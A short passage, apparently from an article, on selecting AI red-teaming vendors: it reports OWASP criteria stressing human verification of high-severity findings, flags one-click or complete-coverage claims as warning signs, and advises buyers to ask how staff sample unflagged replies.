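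OWASP's separate criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor are more explicit about human checks. *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they list human verification of high-severity findings as a core expectation, and claims of one-click testing or complete coverage as warning signs. A buyer should also ask how many unflagged replies the vendor's staff read and how they chose those replies, since verifying the findings won't uncover missed failures.
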